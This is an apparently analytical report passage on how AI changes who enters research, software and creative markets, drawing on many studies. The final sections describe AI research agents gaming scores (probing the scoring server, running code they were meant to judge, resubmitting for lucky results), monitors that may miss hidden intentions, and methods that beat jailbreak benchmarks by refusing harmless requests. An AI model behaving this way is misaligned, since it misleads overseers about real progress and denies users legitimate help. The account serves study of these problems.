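Better prose may also help authors less than it used to. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. If reviewers can no longer judge authors by their prose, they may rely more on authors' names and institutions, which would cancel some of the benefit to unknown authors.

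### Careers and topics in the natural sciences

Scientists used machine learning decades before chatbots, so its relationship to their careers can be studied over a longer period. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. About 311,000 of them used AI methods, from early statistical classifiers to language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after about 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

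These comparisons probably overstate the effect of AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so a scientist with 50 papers had far more chances to have used it at least once than a scientist with five. Hao and colleagues still find an advantage when they compare people with similar early careers, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Their data also exclude computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment research.

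The figures on teams bear more directly on entry. Here "junior" means someone who has not yet led a project.

| Average per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |

Junior researchers did better individually in AI research, but each project had room for fewer of them. Fengli Xu, who co-wrote the study, described in an interview asking audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research (Brown 2026, *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*). Few hands went up. When Xu offered them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% said yes. An AI agent that works like a junior PhD student would therefore be useful to almost every laboratory, including those that now train PhD students.

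Research that used AI also covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI study cited each other 22% less than usual. Citations were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. Hao and colleagues think scientists crowd into areas with plenty of data. In alignment research, the equivalent would be crowding around existing benchmarks, where newcomers with an agent, like everyone else, can get results quickly.

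Evidence from the years since ChatGPT points the other way. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. The share publishing in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, almost a quarter above the earlier trend, and publications spread more evenly across topics. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) likewise found that AlphaFold shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures were previously unknown. These results are compatible with the earlier evidence, because tools that need large datasets draw researchers towards topics with plenty of data, while a chatbot that explains an unfamiliar field makes it easier to move into that field.

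Zheng and colleagues compared each paper's references with those its author had recently used. Established scientists moved further from their earlier references after 2022, while junior scientists' citing habits hardly changed. People whose writing showed strong signs of AI had already been moving further than others before 2022, though the gap widened afterwards. If alignment research follows this pattern, its new contributors will often be experienced scientists from other fields. That would help a field short of research taste, but it would do less for students hoping to start their careers there.

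### Fewer people on each task

Author lists show who was on a team but not what each person did. The journal PLOS ONE asks authors to report this in 14 standard categories, from conceiving the study to writing software. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses these reports for 117,211 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and groups the categories into six kinds of task.

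| Task | Change in the share of the team taking part, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing | −2.7 percentage points |
| Conceiving the study and its methods | −2.6 |
| Coordination | −1.4 |
| Analysis and experiments | −0.9 |
| Data and coding | About the same, after years of growth |

Funding, the sixth task, showed no reliable change. Bianchini and Coroama's explanation is that AI lets each person do more alone, so a team needs fewer people on each task. This can happen even where AI enables more people to do a task. If everyone on the team can now analyse the data, the team has a reason to leave it to one person. Team members also each took on slightly fewer kinds of task and overlapped less with their colleagues.

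Almost all of the change came from teams that had not published together before. Data from established teams may therefore understate how much AI changes the way people work, since new teams can plan around AI from the start.

The effects are small. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 percentage points means one fewer person helping to conceive the study in about every four papers. Bianchini and Coroama did not observe who used AI, and every team had access to it from the same date, so other changes after 2022 could be responsible. Records of what people use AI for also fit their explanation poorly. Bianchini and Coroama cite an analysis by Codreanu and colleagues (2026) of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, 42% of which involved data analysis and modelling. Yet the share of people working on data and coding was no lower in 2025 than in 2022. In OpenAI figures that they also cite,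 only about 7% of scientific requests to ChatGPT in mid-2026 were for ideas and hypotheses, yet the share of people who helped to conceive studies fell.

Other evidence also points to smaller teams, but not to fewer young people. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 144,930 articles from PLOS and Nature journals. They found that text with stronger signs of AI came from teams that were smaller and had fewer years of experience on average. The link with team size was weaker in the Nature journals. However, young authors may just use AI more, and text by less fluent English writers can also score higher for signs of AI.

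If roles keep narrowing, juniors will see less of each project. Students used to learn how the parts fit together by sitting in on the design, running part of the analysis and drafting a section. A student who only checks an agent's code may learn much less, even if they are still named on the paper.

### New entry rules at arXiv and ICLR

More submissions mean more work for screeners and reviewers. Li and colleagues describe how arXiv and ICLR both tightened their rules in 2026. Since January, arXiv has automatically approved new submitters only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the relevant part of arXiv. Other new submitters need a personal endorsement. For its 2027 conference, ICLR lets each author appear on only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The rule builds on reciprocal reviewing, in which people who submit papers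 also review others. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a reciprocal-reviewing requirement for 2026.

The arXiv rule will make little difference to a student whose supervisor is a co-author, since the supervisor can presumably submit the paper. It is harder on people who work alone or only with other newcomers, for whom an AI agent might otherwise have substituted for a research group. A biologist with 30 journal articles and a university address also needs an endorser for a first computer science preprint, because publications elsewhere do not count. Li and colleagues argue that such rules should recognise experience from outside the platform because so many entrants have it.

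The ICLR rule burdens newcomers less, because they can still submit one paper without knowing anyone. It mainly limits people who would use AI to produce many papers without reviewing any. Li and colleagues favour this approach because a field that grows by adding authors also adds potential reviewers. That works only if the new authors can review well, and someone who has contributed to one paper with four or more co-authors may not be ready to. Meanwhile, a co-author who qualifies as a reviewer becomes more valuable, and most people who qualify are incumbents.

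Both rules make contacts more important at a time when AI is reducing the need for technical help from other people. Alignment training programmes could supply those contacts fairly easily by finding an arXiv endorser for participants whose work deserves one and by teaching participants to review. Reviewing would also show a programme which participants can judge whether a polished result is sound.

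## Programming and creative markets since 2022

Software records are more complete than publishing records, which show who wrote a paper but rarely whether anyone used it. Millions of programmers share their work on GitHub, a website that records who changed which code and when, and app stores record how many people install the finished product. Sellers of books, images and games keep similar records. Data from these markets can therefore show whether AI brought in new producers, whether anyone accepted their work and whether it found an audience.

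On GitHub, a commit is a saved change to a program's code. A pull request is a request for a project's maintainers to review changes and merge them into the shared version. A release is a version the project publishes for people to use.

More people are trying to write software than ever. GitHub gained more than 36 million users in the year to October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), and almost 80% of new users tried its AI assistant, Copilot, in their first week. But a new account may belong to a student who never returns or an experienced programmer who used to work elsewhere. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The same figures imply that people also started more pull requests themselves, up from roughly 90 million a month to as many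 as 165 million.

### Gains for novices and veterans

Studies seem to disagree about who gains most from AI. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found gains only among experienced programmers. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries. To train it on comparable human and AI code, they had one AI model describe human-written functions in English and another write new functions from the descriptions.

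By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that American developers published. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output at different times. Using AI for 29% of one's code was associated with 3.6% more commits, but the whole effect came from senior developers, who made 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain. Senior developers also got almost all of the benefit of branching out into unfamiliar kinds of software.

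These data end before coding agents became widely used in 2025, so they mostly measure the effects of chatbots and code completion. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the classifier also make the estimated gains too small.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the opposite pattern. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records and Microsoft's internal data to see when each one adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The table shows results five to seven months after developers adopted an interactive agent, which edits code alongside the programmer. The last column is approximate because it applies the percentage gains to the earlier averages.

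| Developers, by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain with an agent | Commits a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | +217% | 1.3 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | +113% | 3.2 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | +79% | 7.5 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | +62% | 33.5 |

The least active people tripled their output, but they started from almost nothing, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters grew from about 20 commits a week to 32. The top quarter's share of all commits fell only slightly, from 77% to 74%. These results are weak evidence that agents spread the work more evenly.

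Newer tools can't explain the whole disagreement with Daniotti and colleagues, because Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern for code completion in 2022, when the least active quarter gained 85% and the most active quarter gained 21%. How each study defined a novice probably matters more. Daniotti and colleagues counted years on GitHub, while Demirer and colleagues counted recent public commits. A veteran who joined GitHub long ago and writes private code for a bank is experienced by the first measure but barely active by the second.

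Demirer and colleagues also left out entrants. They measured gains relative to each person's earlier output, so they had to drop anyone who had made no commits in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. A biologist who writes their first program with an agent would not appear in the data.

Company records give a better measure of seniority. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year and paid for as much AI as they wanted. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared people before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times by the end of the period.

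| Rank | Average gain after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Individual contributors (the most junior) | +27% |
| Senior engineers | +42% |
| Staff engineers | +39% |
| Principal engineers | +38% (only 16 people) |
| Managers | +86% |

The differences among the engineering ranks are small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained most, probably because many had mostly stopped writing code and could now start again. Alignment research leads may similarly use AI agents to go back to running experiments. That would increase the number of people doing experimental work without adding anyone to the field.

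The gain from AI depended more on the age of the code than on the engineer's seniority. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers on large, mature projects. Many alignment experiments start from fairly small, recent codebases, so the 44% figure probably applies better to them.

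### From code to software that people use

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages for developers who had adopted code completion, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
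| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that every stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before, and that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. With their estimates, output at each stage is

(0.75 × *U*⁻³ + 0.25 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *U* is what arrives from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, both as multiples of their earlier levels. If *U* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 43%. If *U* becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 59%. Part of the gain disappears again at each later stage, so if AI made writing code free and changed nothing else, releases would rise by about 9%.

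Demirer and colleagues fitted this formula to data on code completion, which raised releases by 10%. Agents raised releases more because they also help with later stages, such as preparing a whole pull request. The limits the formula describes can therefore loosen as AI improves, but only when AI also takes over later stages.

The figure for releases covers only people who had recently published one, so it excludes first releases. App store counts include them but don't show whether a new app comes from a new developer. New iPhone apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google's Android store reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025 after a long decline, and have since recovered to about 60,000,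 half their 2020 level.

People did not use more new software as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat for iPhone and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did little for users. That seems right for the typical extra app, but the number of successful apps can rise even when a larger share of apps fail. The share of iPhone apps that got at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps than before reached ten ratings. In that case, more developers may have found a small audience while the total audience stayed the same.

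The data can't show whether the extra apps were bad or people never found them. The distinction matters for alignment research because better training would help newcomers whose results are weak, but those with good results that nobody reads need someone to draw attention to their work.

### Who reviews the extra code

At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by letting AI do much of the reviewing.

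| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all pull requests got human approval without any comment, both before and after. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month at both the start and the end, and this measure of careful reviewing is the most useful figure for judging supervision capacity. At three a month, a reviewer would need more than a year to comment on every pull request that one developer now submits in a month.

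Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But developers can only undo a mistake after someone notices it, and people at the company were checking less closely. Software mistakes tend to show up when customers use the product, whereas a flawed comparison in an alignment experiment can go unnoticed in the literature for years.

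AI developers show a similar decline in checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

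Open-source projects have less control over who sends them work, and many of their maintainers are volunteers. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) warns that the influx of newer developers "can also be a burden" and suggests that projects use AI to reduce maintainers' workload.

Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, which covers 22,953 AI-assisted pull requests by 1,719 people and compares the less experienced half with the more experienced half. The less experienced half changed 1.5 times as many files per pull request and received 4.52 times as many review comments. Maintainers accepted 31% fewer of their pull requests, which took about five times as long to resolve.

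Their measure of experience is crude:

experience = lifetime commits ÷ age of the GitHub account.

The experience measure is based on how often someone commits, not how long they have been programming. Someone who made 1,000 commits over ten years scores 100 a year, the same as someone who made 50 in their first six months. An expert who mostly writes private code would count as inexperienced. The large multiple for comments also starts from a low base. For routine maintenance, for example, the less experienced group averaged 0.86 comments per pull request, against 0.13 for the more experienced group.

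The comparison also does not show that AI caused the gap, because it includes no pull requests written without AI. Maintainers accepted less from inexperienced people long before 2022. AI has plausibly changed the number and size of the pull requests that such people can send.

Asdaque and colleagues also read the 15 pull requests from less experienced users that had drawn the most comments. In one, the author kept resubmitting code to adjust time limits, probably because they couldn't reproduce the project's testing system on their own computer. In another, the new feature worked but didn't fit the project's privacy rules. In both cases the agent had written reasonable code, but both the agent and its user lacked enough context about the project. A newcomer to alignment research may have the same trouble with conventions that no paper explains, such as which comparisons reviewers expect.

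*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found a seemingly milder result. It compared "core" developers, the fifth who had contributed most to their project, with everyone else, across 9,427 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted 72.8% of core developers' pull requests and 72.3% of other people's. The gap appeared later, when 85.8% of core developers' accepted changes reached the project's main version, compared with 77.8% of other people's.

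In more than nine out of ten accepted cases, the person who gave the agent its task also merged the result, so acceptance here is mostly not an independent judgment. Core developers were more careful when they did this, merging without running any automatic tests 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. The study excludes anyone who made no pull requests before 2025, so its "peripheral" developers aren't newcomers to GitHub, and some may be experts who mainly work on other projects.

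These studies suggest that AI makes it easy for people outside a project's core to produce changes, but getting those changes accepted still depends on knowing the project. Maintainers could ask newcomers for smaller changes that have already passed the automatic tests. In alignment research, a mentor could similarly ask a junior researcher to rerun one experiment and include its checks before accepting ten new ones.

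### Junior jobs in software

None of these studies counts how many junior programmers companies hire, and Leigh found the payroll evidence on that mixed. One small clue comes from the company studied by He et al., where total pull requests tripled while pull requests per active developer doubled. The number of people submitting code must therefore have grown by about half, so the company did not use fewer people even though each produced more.

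That is only one company, and it was growing. Some of the extra contributors may have been managers, and the figures don't show how many were recent graduates.

The company's experience also gives employers reasons to hire both junior and senior engineers. Relative to their earlier output, juniors gained about as much from AI as seniors did, so AI didn't make them worse value for money at writing code. But the company was running short of careful reviewers, and experienced people are usually better at reviewing. Employers who notice this may hire someone senior next. Alignment organisations face the same choice and have less money to correct a mistake.

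AI also adds to the cost of each new hire. Spending on the company's main coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly amount is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but it is a lot for a student who hopes to build a public record of alignment work before getting a job offer.

### People who take up a new role

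Someone who enters a field with AI's help may not get the same results as its established members. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, offers a partial test because the asker can mark one answer as accepted. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after for "consumers", who had mostly asked questions before, and "producers", who had mostly answered them.

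After ChatGPT appeared, consumers who still answered questions wrote more answers on average, and their answers resembled ChatGPT's more closely than before. The share of their answers that askers accepted fell by about two percentage points and kept falling. Producers wrote fewer answers, but the share accepted rose by about two points.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as wider participation without equal recognition. Their own breakdown of the consumers makes the first half doubtful.

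| Consumers who answered questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both before and after ChatGPT | 2,802 |
| Only before | 4,506 |
| Only after | 611 |

About 7,300 consumers answered at least one question in the year before, but only about 3,400 did in the year after. The average rose mainly because people who rarely answered had left, while those who stayed answered about as often as before. Only 611 people took up the new role, and they averaged slightly fewer answers than those who had stayed. The higher average seems to reflect a shrinking website keeping its most active members more than AI turning askers into experts.

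The decline in acceptance is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues checked whether consumers had moved to harder questions or faced more competing answers, and neither explained it. The answers may have contained more mistakes, or askers may have come to prefer people with a track record. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, which could also have made askers suspicious of answers that read as if AI had written them.

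The data end in November 2023, when AI often got programming questions wrong. A current model would presumably give better answers, but then the asker could get them directly from the model instead of through a stranger.

Producers also asked a larger share of their questions about new subjects. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of their questions had a topic label that had not existed before, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. Knowing which questions are new is part of research taste, and easier access to answers doesn't seem to have eliminated the difference between the two groups.

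### Books, images and games

Supply grew most in books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Readers still benefited, because many niche books each pleased a few people.

Average quality can fall without eliminating that benefit, as happened with digital music. When the number of books triples, their average value to readers can fall by up to two-thirds before the total value falls, ignoring the time readers spend searching for good books. But the number of books is a poor measure of the number of authors, because someone who generates 50 short guidebooks with AI adds 50 titles and at most one writer.

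The market for stock images is closer to the case where AI replaces existing producers. Goldberg and Lam (2026) studied a stock image marketplace and found that supply expanded greatly and incumbents lost ground. Buyers of a stock photo often want any decent picture of, say, a handshake, so one supplier can easily replace another. Routine alignment work might be similar. If a company needs a standard test run on a new model, it has no reason to care whether a veteran, a newcomer or an AI agent runs it.

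In the games industry, participation has grown while companies have cut jobs. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, a working paper by Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), reports that game companies cut roughly 44,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025. Over the same years, the number of independent games released annually on Steam, the main store for computer games, nearly doubled to 10,676. Independent games earned 48% of Steam's revenue from full games by 2024, twice their share in 2018.

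Much of this shift began before generative AI. Free tools for building games had been spreading for a decade, and since 2017 anyone has been able to publish on Steam for $100. AI's part in the job losses is also unclear, since only 6% of the surveyed workers affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as a reason. Some people who lost jobs may have become independent developers, in which case some of the new participants were incumbents.

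Most of the new games earn little. Steam had 9,654 releases of all kinds in 2020 and more than 20,000 in 2025, but only about 300 of the 2025 games, or about 1.5%, took in more than $1 million. If the number of such hits stays roughly fixed, each doubling of releases halves a newcomer's chance of having one.

Madanamootoo and Alla's main claim is that AI removes the need for a producer, the person who plans a game's development. Their evidence comes from an AI planning tool that Madanamootoo co-founded. It wrote a plan in about five minutes for less than a dollar, compared with an estimated one to two weeks of a producer's time, worth $2,400 to $4,800. They measured time on 40 plans and cost on 64. These measurements don't show how the plans compare in quality with human ones or how many became finished games. Madanamootoo and Alla also argue that cheap plans will bring in developers from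 poorer countries, but they acknowledge that they did not measure this.

A separate comparison found that players liked games made partly with AI about as much as other games, with a median of 86% positive reviews. But the researchers found data for only 86 of the 200 AI-assisted games they sampled, and those 86 had already attracted a fair number of reviews. The many games that nobody reviewed are missing, so the comparison shows that games made partly with AI can be good, but not how often they are.

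### Attempts, acceptance and audience

The markets look much less alike once the three stages are set side by side.

| Market | Attempts | Accepted or finished work | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub developers who use AI | 2.8 times the commits | 1.3 times the releases | Not measured |
| iPhone apps | More code behind each app, probably | 2 to 3 times as many new apps | Same total use in the first three months |
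| Stack Overflow, former askers | Fewer than half as many people answering | Smaller share accepted | Not measured |
| Amazon books | Not measured | 3 times as many new books | Small audiences for many niche books |
| Steam games | Not measured | Twice as many releases as in 2020 | About 300 games above $1 million |

The amount of finished work grew most where publishing required little or no review for quality. Amazon and Steam let almost anyone publish, and the app stores check mainly whether an app follows their rules. Where a person had to judge quality, the gains were smaller or went to people who were already established. Alignment research has both kinds of outlet. Anyone can post a result on a forum, but a company's safety team will want to know whether the result is true before changing how it trains a model.

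Audiences barely grew in any market except perhaps books, where readers have varied tastes that a new title can serve. Specialised topics in alignment research have at most a few hundred close readers, who can't read three times as much just because three times as many people are writing.

The size of the audience matters less in alignment research than in apps or games, though. A result with only one user has succeeded if that user is the engineer who decides how to train the next model, and a count of readers or citations would miss that success. Funders who want to know whether newcomers are contributing could ask companies and senior researchers which results changed a decision in the past year, and look up who produced them.

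## Experiments with AI systems that do alignment research

In the software and publishing records, a person still chose the problem and submitted the result, however much of the work AI did. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. Anthropic tested such agents in two studies in 2026, and they outscored experienced people in both. But both studies used problems whose solutions could be scored, and the people had far fewer chances to improve their scores.

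### How an automated alignment researcher works

The system that Chen and colleagues built for the August study is the more elaborate of the two. People first choose an alignment failure, such as lying under pressure, and three to five benchmarks that measure it. The agents then take over:

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with a recipe for each published method.
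2. Five research agents read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. Each picks a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it can't change its reasoning afterwards.
3. Another AI system reads the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The research agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
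5. A separate program tests the trained model on questions the agent never sees, and returns a score.
6. The agent posts its score and code to a shared forum, then starts again with a new method.

The agents, which work for up to 48 hours per run, depend heavily on what people have already published. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. Removing the forum lowered the result by about six points. Each comparison uses single runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

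### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study took on a problem that matters if AI systems come to know more than the people supervising them. Researchers imitate that situation by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. Ideally the strong model, the "student", learns what the labels were meant to show without picking up its teacher's mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

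(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between *W* and *C*.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

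The comparison favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112. The agents could invent new methods, while the people were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test.

Still, the agents' best method also worked on two new datasets. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding performance worse.

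The agents' work was less successful at production scale. Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so they may have left a better one untested at this scale. They suspect that they adapted the method too crudely. Fitting a method to a company's training system takes knowledge of that system, which gives people inside the company an advantage that public benchmarks don't measure.

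### Attempts to game the score

Some agents scored well without solving the problem. In maths, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, where the student had to judge whether a program worked, an agent ran the program instead. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

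Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Cheating was rarer in August, when Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the monitor that caught them was an AI system that read the agents' reasoning, and it may miss an agent that hides its intentions better.

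Someone has to look for tricks like these, and the work grows with the number of agents. Newcomers could do part of it, since anyone who reads the log can see that an agent ran a program it was supposed to judge. Noticing that a method exploits an accidental pattern in the data is harder, because it takes a good idea of what a genuine solution would look like.

### Experts with one attempt each

The August study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help). The agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The 28 people in the comparison had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to search for papers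 and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own.

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted proposals for someone else to run and never got to fix what went wrong. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, each from a separate attempt.

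The scoring rule made a single attempt especially risky. The overall score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if a method brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks. A proposal that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, although the ordinary average is 40%. An agent would see the zero within the hour and adjust. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much to count.

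Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. It also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. These figures imply that one researcher's idea closed more than 60% of the gap and most of the others closed very little. Experience alone was a poor predictor of whose untested idea would work.

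The agents were also cheap, at roughly $4 an hour by Chen and colleagues' estimate, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. The $4 covers only use of the AI model, whereas April's $22 also included the cost of training. Five agents working for 48 hours would produce about 150 tested ideas for $960 plus computing, while one expert working for eight hours would produce one untested idea for $1,200.

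A newcomer could afford that too, and Anthropic has published the code for both systems. But the low price gives a company no reason to hire the newcomer, since it can run the same agents itself.

### What changed in the retitled version

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Its abstract describes the human proposals as "one-shot". It also says the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities, a qualifier the first version mostly omitted. The headline figures are the same.

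The word "largely" matters because, according to the first version's appendix, the trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The automatic check passed all ten because, with 200 test questions, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be due to chance, but drops in all ten cases probably aren't. An agent that sees only "pass" has no reason to investigate, but an experienced researcher reading the results side by side might.

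### Why human ideas didn't help the agents

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when experts suggest a direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. Giving each agent in a team of five a different human idea didn't help either. Those teams explored a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts.

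The April study seems to have found the opposite. Giving each agent its own starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals, helped a lot. Without the starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes proposing directions as "the only meaningful role a human played" in that research.

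People also chose the problem, built the datasets and removed patterns that an agent could exploit. Anthropic kept the human directions to the agents deliberately vague, and someone who had read one good survey of the field could probably have written them. By August the agents had a survey of their own, which may be why human directions no longer helped.

The best human and AI methods for deception support this explanation. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and both came with citations to earlier papers on the idea. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Human expertise was therefore essential to the agents' success, but it reached them through the literature. Having an expert who knew that literature suggest where to start added nothing. As Chen and colleagues point out, the experiment tests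 who sets the direction, not whether human ideas are useful.

Anthropic suggests that a large number of attempts may make up for a lack of research taste. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works but only one in 50 of an agent's. An agent with 150 independent attempts would find at least one good idea 95% of the time, compared with 20% for an expert with one attempt. But something has to pick out the good idea. A score does this with almost no effort, while expert review of 150 attempts could take hundreds of hours.

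On problems where results can be scored reliably, AI probably closes the gap between newcomers and experts without helping either. If an expert's idea doesn't improve the agents' results, a newcomer's is unlikely to, and the agents can work without either of them once the run has started.

### Choosing what to measure

The results depended heavily on work that people did before the run. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. On jailbreaks, methods could raise the score by making the model refuse harmless requests as well.

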